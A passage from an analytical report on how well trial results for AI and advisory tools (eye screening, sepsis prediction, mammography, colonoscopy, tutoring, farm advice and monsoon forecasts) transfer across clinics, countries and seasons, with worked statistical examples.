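How many false alarms a clinic can accept depends on how easily they can be checked. If a specialist can look at the photograph again the same afternoon, a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve, but if the patient must travel for a day, the clinic may prefer to set the tool to raise fewer false alarms, even though it will then miss more disease.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

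Google first tested its AI eye-screening system in clinics in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. The AI could in principle give a result in ten minutes, with what its developers called specialist-level accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system.

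MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to reject poor photographs, and nurses were working quickly, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also sent images to remote servers, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

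Accuracy on readable images does not measure any of this. The researchers fixed part of the problem by changing the procedure rather than the model. Eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's records, so clinics no longer automatically referred every patient whose image was rejected (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The system's accuracy remained high in Thailand. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same images, and specificity was almost identical. Still, the clinics referred 31.5% of patients, some because of unreadable images or poor eyesight.

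Image quality remains a problem in newer deployments. In the Indian sample, the system rejected 20.9% of photographs, while expert graders found only 13.1% unreadable, so some of the rejections came from its cautious setting. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. A clinic with older patients should therefore expect more wasted visits. Staff training also affects image quality. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics.

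Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, ran three commercial AI products on the same photographs of 250 people with diabetes in north India, taken with a low-cost camera. Human graders found retinopathy in 27% of eyes. One product reported it in 89% and another in 21%. A product approved by the US regulator, the FDA, had already left the study because an interim analysis found its specificity too low, so approval did not guarantee that it would work with this camera and these patients.

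The researchers chose the product with the best overall accuracy, had its developer improve it, and installed it at a health center in Punjab. They sealed the windows of a room and sat patients in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils. The software's quality check was too lenient here, rejecting only 4 of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 unreadable, many because of cataracts. The software reported retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders in 189, so it must have missed at least a third of the diseased eyes. The published sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy can't be right, and the authors seem to have swapped it with the specificity. For disease serious enough to refer, sensitivity was 79%.

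Finding disease helps only if patients then get treatment. The health center referred 64 people, and the researchers reached 28 of them by telephone a month later. Nine of the 28 had followed the advice, but five of those had gone to facilities without eye care. The most common reason patients gave for not going was the harvest. Even a perfectly accurate tool would have done little for most of the people it flagged, while a district with an eye clinic nearby could benefit much more from the same software.

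### Sepsis alarms and their thresholds

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works better when it starts early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

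Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct.

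The drop from 0.8 to 0.63 does not measure how much worse the model works in a new hospital, because it came partly from a change of definition. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted. The Michigan team used a stricter clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise.

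Later studies used one definition across several hospitals and still found large differences. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, report AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one such study. The lowest figure came from a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis and one of the highest from a hospital where 4% did. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

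The prevalence formula holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, so if a hospital has more sepsis, a larger share of its alarms should be correct. If its patients are also harder to classify, the increase will be smaller, and the hospital can't work out how much smaller from its prevalence alone.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new version outperformed the first at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would miss more cases than expected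 if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more alarms if it used Michigan's.

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its AUC was 0.92 and 20% of its alarms were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, its AUC was 0.85, but a higher share of its alarms (26%) were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients analysed there as at MetroHealth.

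Laboratory routines also mattered. In a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude sepsis patients who met the criteria during that hour without one. These were 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory will have more patients whom the model can't help in time, and they are not included in the published AUC.

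### What the staff would have found anyway

Even an accurate diagnostic aid can add little if clinicians already recognize most of the cases it flags. In the 2021 Michigan study, the first Epic model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Clinicians were already treating the other patients it caught. The same model might find more untreated patients in a hospital where staff recognize sepsis later. Good usual care also limited what an AI aid could add in the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier.

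Usual care determines Y(0), the outcome without the tool, so a tool can have different effects in two countries even when outcomes with the tool are identical. The best-documented example is breast screening.

### The MASAI trial

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

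*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three main analyses. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). The number of readings fell by 44%.

Finding more cancers at screening is useful mainly if fewer dangerous ones appear later. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper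 limit of 18% narrowly met that criterion.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. That is the best estimate, but the interval also allows an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The counts of aggressive subtypes, 43 with AI and 59 without, are encouraging but only descriptive.

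Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may otherwise have surfaced after the two years, and others may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

This is strong evidence for another country that uses double reading, though it comes from one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a large study in Germany, where the screening programme also requires two independent readers. The cardiologist Eric Topol reports that the study included more than 460,000 women, used different software and found a 17.6% higher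 detection rate with AI support. The study was not randomized, so the women whose mammograms got AI support may have differed from the others, but it suggests that the benefit is not limited to Sweden or to Transpara.

The same rule for sending mammograms to a second reader may select different mammograms when the software changes. The Swedish MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. A programme that kept MASAI's rule but installed version 2.1 would probably send more of these cancers to two radiologists.

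### Countries with one reader

MASAI's most advertised saving, a 44% cut in screen readings, would not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The Swedish comparison was with double reading, so the cut brought two readings per examination down to about 1.1. An American clinic that copied the Swedish procedure would start from one reading per examination, so its workload would rise by roughly a tenth.

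The effect on detection is harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that one radiologist finds 68 of every 100 cancers, two find 74, and the Swedish procedure finds 80. The procedure then finds 6 more cancers than double reading and 12 more than single reading. By this reasoning, MASAI understates what a single-reading country would gain from adopting the whole procedure. But an American clinic would more likely give its one radiologist the software without adding a second reader for high-risk cases, an arrangement MASAI did not test.

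AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American study by Ambinder and colleagues that tested AI with single reading and found no significant benefit. Prospective research on single reading elsewhere has been more favourable, so the question is still open. The PRISM trial should help to settle it. According to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint's AI software to be tested in $16M trial*, PRISM will randomize the use of Transpara at centers in five American states, and Topol puts its size at 400,000 women. MASAI also used Transpara, so comparing the two trials could show how far the benefit depends on usual care, although the software version, the machines and the patients will differ too.

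Neither trial has the right comparison for a country with too few radiologists to read its mammograms. Women there might wait months for a result, or never have a mammogram. A tool that was only as good as a radiologist could do more good there than it did in Sweden, if the country could treat the cancers the tool found.

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In colonoscopy, the baseline is the doctor's own skill. AI systems analyze the video during the examination and mark possible polyps. Researchers judge these systems by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

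Sánchez cites two randomized trials. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, it raised the rate from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients. Repici's trial had the larger gain in percentage points (14 versus 9), but Wang's had a somewhat larger relative gain. A hospital forecasting its own results has to decide whether to use the absolute or the relative gain. If its doctors already find adenomas in 60% of patients, adding Repici's 14 points gives a forecast of 74%, while applying that trial's proportional increase gives about 81%. Both forecasts may be too high, because doctors who find that many adenomas probably leave fewer for the software to find.

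Trials like these are close to efficacy trials, which test what a tool can do when people use it as intended. A pragmatic trial tests what happens in ordinary care, where doctors may switch the tool off or get used to ignoring its marks. If doctors used it in half their examinations and each use helped as much as in Repici's trial, the average gain would fall from 14 points to 7. The gain would be smaller still if the doctors who used it were the most careful ones, who had the least to gain.

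Using the system as intended also keeps the doctor's attention on the screen. In a busy clinic, a doctor may rely on the software and look less carefully, and long use may weaken unaided skill. A hospital can therefore infer little about routine service from an efficacy result unless it knows how its own doctors will use the system. MASAI was closer to a pragmatic trial, since it ran within Sweden's regular screening programme.

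### When usual care includes AI

Usual care also changes over time, and some of it now includes AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI for mammograms. A new product tested in those regions would have to beat another AI system rather than two unaided radiologists. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had used Epic's first model before they installed the second, so the study compares a new AI with an old one. In the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, most schools already used other practice software with the control students.

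General assistants such as ChatGPT make this harder to control, because students and doctors can use them without anyone arranging it. Suppose that a tutor raises scores by 0.25 SD compared with no AI, and that a general assistant raises them by 0.10 SD. If 60% of the control group use the assistant, and students with the tutor gain nothing more from it, the trial will measure an effect of

0.25 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.19 SD

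The tutor is as good as before, but the control group is doing better. An effect of 0.19 SD is the right forecast for a school whose students use general assistants as much as the control group does, but it is too low for a school without any AI. Overestimating the effect is probably more common. A ministry that relies on an older trial, in which control students had no AI, will expect 0.25 SD from a tutor that now adds only 0.19.

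If the general assistant does harm, as unrestricted GPT-4 did in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a trial that uses it as the comparison will instead overstate the new tool's benefit. A trial comparing their restricted version with unrestricted GPT-4 would find a benefit, even though students learned no more with the restricted version than without AI.

For doctors, the change may have been small at first. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and current models are much stronger, so usual care could improve considerably if doctors learn to use assistants better. Trials are more useful when participants work as they normally do and researchers record which assistants they use and how often. Forbidding general assistants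 in the control group would mean comparing the tool with a kind of care that is disappearing.

### Testing the tool locally

A hospital can answer some of these questions by running the tool on its own patients before anyone acts on the results. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, did this with Epic's second sepsis model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, then ran it on 198,494 later ones without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of sepsis cases by the definition used to train it, and about one alarm in nine was correct. The hospitals could decide whether that was worth the staff time before turning on the alarms. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis, so a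 hospital has to choose a definition before comparing its results with others'.

It is best to test a sepsis tool before it goes live. Once clinicians see alarms, they may order more tests and antibiotics. The usual definitions of sepsis depend on those orders, so the alarms can make the tool look more accurate. Hospitals may also find it hard to turn the alarms off for a later test. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems already depended on them for patient care.

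Small local tests can be misleading when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a clinic that tests 1,000 people will see only about ten cases. If the tool catches nine of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The clinic would need about 140 cases, or about 14,000 patients, to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. It could use known cases from its archives instead, but it would still need ordinary patients to learn how many false alarms to expect. Clinics that use the same cameras and procedures could also pool their data.

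Local revalidation can account for differences in prevalence, cameras or patient population, and it can help a hospital choose a threshold. It can't show whether the tool improves care, because clinicians don't see the tool's output during a silent test. To judge that, a hospital also needs to know how good its care is without the tool. It could start by counting how many sepsis patients its staff now treat late, or how many cancers its radiologists miss. Even an accurate tool can't help much if such cases are rare. If they are common, the tool might help, but the hospital can only find out by comparing clinicians who see its output with clinicians who don't.

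## The season or year of the trial as a limit on what it shows

The fourth premise is that the trial took place in a typical period. This is hard to meet in trials of farm advice, because one season's rain can decide whether farmers gain from following good advice. Only one of the services described below, a set of monsoon forecasts sent out in 2025, used AI. The rest sent messages written by people or forecasts from statistical methods. They are still relevant because weather affects the results of following advice whether or not AI produced the advice.

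### Many farmers, one year

Suppose that researchers give an advisory app to half of the 10,000 farmers in a district and compare harvests at the end of the season. All of the farmers had the same monsoon and sold their crops in the same markets. If the rain that year happened to suit the app's advice, every farmer who had the app shared in the luck. Adding more farmers would not average it out, because the researchers would still have only one year. Their result has three parts:

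estimate = long-run average effect + that year's departure from it + sampling error

An ordinary confidence interval allows only for sampling error. It cannot account for variation in the effect between years, because a single year of data does not show how large that variation is.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the app raised harvests by 4% in a one-season trial, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The usual 95% interval runs from about 2% to 6%. If the true effect varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the interval for the long-run average is 4 ± 1.96 × √(1² + 3²), or about −2% to 10%. Running the same trial in five seasons would narrow it to about 1% to 7%.

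The arithmetic is the same as for variation between sites. But researchers can measure variation between sites in one season by running a trial in many places, while measuring variation between years requires data from several years.

Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, followed 1,352 households in northern Ghana for three years to estimate the return on farmers' planting-time spending, such as ploughing and fertilizer. In one cluster of villages, the estimated return on extra spending was 54% in one year, −192% in the next and 248% in the third. About half of the variance in such estimates was sampling error. With that error removed, returns still had a standard deviation of about 150 percentage points around an average of 34%, and they appeared to vary more from year to year than between clusters.

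Rosenzweig and Udry then combined their estimates of how returns respond to rain with rainfall records covering 65 years in Ghana and 26 in an Indian village. They calculated that an estimate from one random year has only about a 6% chance of falling within 50 percentage points of the long-run average return, even with no sampling error. That figure is probably too low. It implies that returns vary from year to year with a standard deviation of over 600 points, four times what they observed directly in Ghana, although three years of data may have missed the most extreme weather. Even with a standard deviation of 150 points, only about a quarter of single-year estimates would fall within 50 points of the average.

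Comparing wet and dry villages in the same year may not show how results differ between wet and dry years. Rosenzweig and Udry tried this comparison in Ghana, where rainfall can differ a lot over 150 kilometres. They used the villages' results in one year and rainfall in the following years to predict later returns. The correlations between predicted and actual returns were −0.20, 0.38 and 0.44, none clearly different from zero. One problem is that villages with more rain also tend to be richer, so the comparison mixes the effects of rain and wealth.

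The same difficulty arises outside farming. Among small non-farm businesses in Sri Lanka, the return on extra capital was about 25% lower in the dry first quarter than in the rest of the year, probably because farming customers had less to spend. Rosenzweig and Udry also cite a study by Zhang of a well-known deworming trial, in which heavy rain had raised worm loads that year and the estimated benefits may have been up to twice as large as in a typical year. The Port Loko trial of Gemini covered one school term, and the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee covered two years, which is too few to show how much a tutor's effect varies from year to year.

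A single year can be typical, and outside records can help show this. Duflo's study of schooling in Indonesia used earnings from about 1995 and estimated that an extra year of education raised them by 7%. Returns to education there rise with the price of oil, which was then close to its ten-year average. Rosenzweig and Udry calculate that her estimate was only 0.3 percentage points below the average for the decade. Data from 2000, when oil was expensive, would have given a figure about 1.5 points too high.

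### Phone advice for rice farmers in Odisha

Ama Krushi is a free phone service for farmers in the eastern Indian state of Odisha. It sends weekly voice messages on topics such as seeds, fertilizer and pests, adjusted for location, type of land and recent weather. Farmers can also record a question and get a recorded answer from a local agronomist within a few days. The service did not use AI. Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, developed it with the state government and later handed it over to the government.

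*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested a phone advice service with 13,675 rice farmers in five districts. Two of the four authors work for PxD. The researchers recruited 5,204 farmers before the 2021 main season and another 8,471 before the 2022 main season, and invited a random half of each group to join. All of the farmers owned a phone and had said they were interested in free advice. In the first season, the average invited farmer picked up 55% of the calls and spent 28 minutes on the service.

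The researchers surveyed only the first group after the harvests. Over the two seasons, access to the service raised the average farmer's rice harvest by 4.1%. Yield per hectare rose by 1.7%, which could be due to chance. Satellite estimates for the farmers' main plots show a smaller gain of about 0.5% in 2021 and none in 2022, when the estimates covered both groups. The satellite method tends to understate differences between plots, and by 2022 some farmers may have been planting different areas from those the researchers had mapped.

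The averages hide large differences by weather. The table gives the estimated effects for farmers in areas with each kind of bad weather and for those elsewhere.

| Weather | Share of farmers affected | Outcome | Effect in affected areas | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess rain, 2021 | 30% | Harvest | +9% | +1% |
| Cyclone, 2021 | 46% | Harvest | +5% | +2% |
| Too little rain, 2022 | 33% | Severe crop loss | −21% | −3% |
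| River flooding, 2022 | 17% | Severe crop loss | +1% | −17% |

In the areas that were dry in 2022, about 28% of farmers without the service had severe crop loss, meaning they lost more than half their rice crop. The service cut that rate by 5.8 percentage points. In the flooded areas, 45% of farmers without the service lost that much, and farmers with it did no better. The river rose suddenly, and advice about seeds or fertilizer could not have saved a flooded field.

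These comparisons are less certain than the overall gain in harvest. After the researchers corrected for 36 comparisons, the 9% gain and the 21% reduction each had a *p*-value of 0.07. The differences between affected and unaffected areas had *p*-values of about 0.20, so the advice may not help more in bad weather. The 9% also depends on a single storm, which dropped its rain over two days in early September 2021, so Cole and colleagues observed how the advice performs in such a storm only once, even though they have data on thousands of farmers.

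### How the average changes with the weather

If the estimates are right, the average effect depends on how often bad weather strikes. In 2021 the service added about 199 kg to the average harvest in areas with excess rain and 28 kg elsewhere, so

average gain = share affected × 199 + (1 − share affected) × 28

The trial districts had an unusually wet year. Across Odisha, excess rain affected 21% of farmers in 2021, compared with 6% in an average year between 2014 and 2023. The 28 kg estimate is not distinguishable from zero, so the last column shows the result if the true effect elsewhere is zero.

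| Share of farmers with excess rain | Average gain | Average gain if there is no effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (trial districts, 2021) | 79 kg | 60 kg |
| 21% (whole state, 2021) | 64 kg | 42 kg |
| 6% (whole state, average year) | 38 kg | 12 kg |

In an average year, the state could expect half the trial's gain or less, even if every farmer used the service as the trial's farmers did and responded just as well.

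This forecast can be checked against the second season, 2022. The trial districts had no excess rain that year, so the formula predicts a gain of 28 kg, but the survey found 126 kg. The gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the errors in the two years are independent, so it could be chance. It could also mean that the service helps in kinds of weather the formula leaves out, such as the dry spell of 2022. If so, an official who looked only at excess rain would expect too little from the service in a normal year.

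The choice of year also affects whether the service seems worth its cost. Cole and colleagues estimate that it returned about $9 to farmers for every dollar spent in 2021, counting only farmers with excess rain. That year was unusually wet, which raised the estimate. With 6% of farmers affected instead of 21%, the return falls to $2.70. They still expect about $10 in the long run, because the cost per farmer, which was high early on, fell as the number of users grew from 1.4 million to over 5 million and the total budget stayed at about $1 million.

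### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

The results of a weather forecast trial depend even more on the year, because the forecast changes from year to year. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a 2022 trial in 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana. Researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, 50 to receive crop insurance based on a weather index, and 100 to receive neither. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced the forecast about 40 days ahead, using a statistical method, not AI.

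Farmers in Telangana want an early monsoon because it gives them a longer growing season. The forecast was for an average start, between 11 and 19 June. Farmers who had expected the rain later got good news and planted 21% more land than similar farmers in comparison villages. Those who had expected it earlier got bad news and planted 22% less. Farmers who had expected roughly the forecast date did not change how much they planted.

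The average effect on planted land therefore depends on how many farmers get each kind of news. If a third of farmers are in each group and their farms are equally large, the average change is close to zero. In a year with a forecast of late rain, perhaps 70% of farmers would get bad news and 10% good news. If each group responded as in 2022, planted land would fall by about 13%. Someone who judged the service by planted land would see almost no effect in the first year and harm in the second, though the forecast could be equally useful in both.

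Profits are also hard to interpret. Farmers with bad news earned an estimated $341 less from their crops, which is consistent with planting less, but more of them appear to have run businesses outside farming. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the results, found no clear change in profits for farmers with good news, in a year when severe floods disrupted the harvest. According to J-PAL, the newer analysis suggests a gain of about $493 for these farmers when it excludes those affected by the floods, though the estimate is imprecise. Farmers who plant more land may also be more likely to have some of it flooded, so excluding flooded farmers could bias the comparison. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across everyone who received the forecast.

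The forecast was also very accurate in 2022, so the trial cannot show what happens when it is wrong. When researchers ran the method on the past fifty years of weather, it was right about 73% of the time. If a correct forecast is worth $100 to a farmer and an incorrect one costs her $*L*, she gains 0.73 × 100 − 0.27 × *L* on average, which is positive only if *L* is below about $270. A farmer who borrows money to plant extra land could easily lose more than that if the rain comes late. The risk may be smaller now than the fifty-year figure suggests, because the forecast was right in each of the ten years before the trial, which would happen only about 4% of the time at 73% accuracy.

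### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the forecasts in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model based on 124 years of Indian rainfall. Every week, the system gave the probability that lasting rain would begin in each of the next four weeks.

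The 2025 monsoon was unusual because it reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause. On a standard measure of error in probabilities, they were about 20% better than forecasts based on historical average dates, compared with 5–10% better in 2000–2024. Aitken and colleagues point out that their forecasts were about as accurate in 2025 as in a typical year. The advantage grew because forecasts based on the historical dates were less accurate than usual. A trial of the forecasts' benefits that season could therefore have found a larger effect than farmers should expect in most years.

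The value of the forecasts also depends on what farmers can see for themselves. If the rain has not come by late June, a farmer knows that it is late and probably close. For one region, the chance of rain starting in the week after 26 June is 9% based on historical dates alone, but 42% in a model that accounts for the delay. Over 2000 to 2024, the AI system's one-week forecasts improved on historical dates by about 25%, but on this second model by about 15%. Some forecasts also came too late to be useful, because lasting rain had begun in seven of the researchers' grid squares across the country before the first message went out.

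PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomized comparison in Odisha in which farmers in 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) received the forecast by voice call and text, while farmers in 61 other blocks received only the text. Researchers surveyed 2,058 of the farmers about what they remembered, what they planted and how much they harvested. Since both groups got the forecast, the comparison can show what a voice call adds to a text message but not the effect of the forecast itself. The registry entry lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

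Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the forecasts, says they probably generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government invests. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth published this figure before the surveys of farmers, so it was a projection, not a measured result from 2025.

Aitken and colleagues argue that even a trial with a proper control group could not show in one season whether a forecast helps farmers. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. If the rains are then good, her harvest will be smaller than her neighbour's, even though buying the seed was a sensible precaution. They propose looking at whether farmers change their decisions, which researchers can also measure more precisely than income. Their argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast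 correctly. A misleading forecast would change decisions too, so researchers also have to check the probabilities against many years of weather. They can do this without waiting for new seasons, unlike with most other advice.

### Six text-message trials in East Africa

The best evidence that results can carry over from one season to another concerns farmers' decisions. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six randomized trials conducted in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019, with about 128,000 farmers. A public research agency, a social enterprise and a partnership of two non-profits ran the programmes, none of which used AI. They sent maize farmers text messages recommending lime, which reduces soil acidity, and in four of the trials they also recommended particular fertilizers. The researchers measured the effect using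 records of orders and discount coupons rather than farmers' own accounts.

The messages multiplied the odds that a farmer followed the recommendation by 1.22 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.29). The odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it. An odds ratio of 1.22 raises the share of farmers who buy lime to about 12% if 10% would buy it anyway, and to about 45% if 40% would, so the same ratio can produce different gains in percentage points. This fits what Fabregas and colleagues found. The odds ratios were consistent with a single effect in all six trials, while the gains in percentage points differed slightly and averaged 2 points.

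Only some of the trials found a statistically significant effect, but Fabregas and colleagues think the difference was largely sampling error, as Meager found for much of the variation in microcredit results. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that every new season or organization needs its own trial of a simple message. Still, they acknowledge that six trials are too few for firm conclusions about variation, and all six involved maize farmers in one part of Africa. The effects also faded after one season unless the farmers got more messages.

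### Why decisions may carry over better than harvests

A farmer buys lime before she knows what the season's weather will be. Her decision may depend on whether she trusts the message, can afford the lime and lives near a shop that sells it, and these things often change slowly. Her harvest also depends on everything that happens afterwards. Roughly,

effect on average harvest = extra share of farmers who adopt × what the practice adds that season

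In Kenyan test plots, lime raised maize yields by between 5% and 75%, depending on the area, the soil and the amount. If the messages persuade an extra 2% of farmers to use lime, the same increase in adoption could therefore raise average yields by as little as 0.1% or as much as 1.5%. Income varies further because crop prices change, and prices may shift when many farmers follow the same advice. Rosenzweig and Udry estimate that changes in crop prices alone made the return on planting 50–70% higher in the best year than in the worst.

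The Odisha trial only partly supports this reasoning. Among farmers who transplant rice seedlings, the service improved an index of recommended practices by 0.10 SD in 2021 and 0.11 SD in 2022, so its effect on behaviour was steady. But the average harvest gains of 3.2% and 4.9% were not detectably different between the two years either. Two seasons are too few to show which effect is more stable.

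Farmers' decisions can also vary heavily from year to year when the advice they receive does. Advice to use lime on acidic soil stays the same every season, but the Telangana forecast led some farmers to plant more and others to plant less. An AI adviser that adjusts its answers to the weather, pests and prices is probably more like the forecast. Trials of one such tool, the chatbot Farmer.Chat, are unfinished. If they cover only one season, even the effect they find on what farmers plant may not hold in the next.

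## What the measured outcome stands for

The fifth premise is that the outcome researchers measured stands for the benefit the decision-maker wants. A health ministry wants fewer people to die or stay ill, and an education ministry wants adults who can use what they learned at school. Few trials last long enough to observe either, so researchers measure an earlier outcome instead. This may be a process outcome, meaning how well people did the work, such as the quality of a clinician's notes, or a short-term result, such as a test score at the end of term.

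### When a nearer measure can stand in for a later one

Suppose that a tool improves a nearer measure, which in turn affects the later outcome. Then

effect on later outcome = (effect on nearer measure × change in later outcome per unit of nearer measure) + effect by any other route

A trial that stops at an early measure, before the final outcome, estimates only the tool's effect on that measure. Researchers have to take the relationship between the early measure and the final outcome from other studies, and assume that the tool doesn't affect the final outcome in any other way. The relationship causes the most trouble, because it has to show how the final outcome changes when the tool changes the early measure. This may differ from how the two already vary together between people.

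Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy, for example, because a higher rate goes with a lower risk that the patient later develops or dies of colorectal cancer. But a doctor may have a high rate because they look carefully, which also turns up the large or flat growths that matter most. If AI raises the rate mainly by marking tiny polyps, a ten-point increase from AI will prevent fewer cancers than the same increase from careful looking. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, finds no confirmed link yet between AI-assisted detection and fewer deaths. It also warns that finding mostly tiny polyps may lead to overdiagnosis and more repeat examinations.

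A proxy is most trustworthy when earlier trials of similar tools measured both the proxy and the outcome it stands for, and found that the two changed together. Almost no AI tools have this kind of evidence. The closest example comes from a network of Kenyan clinics, where researchers studied the same diagnostic aid twice.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi that together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at set points in the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes the decision. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice and did so in only about 60% of visits.

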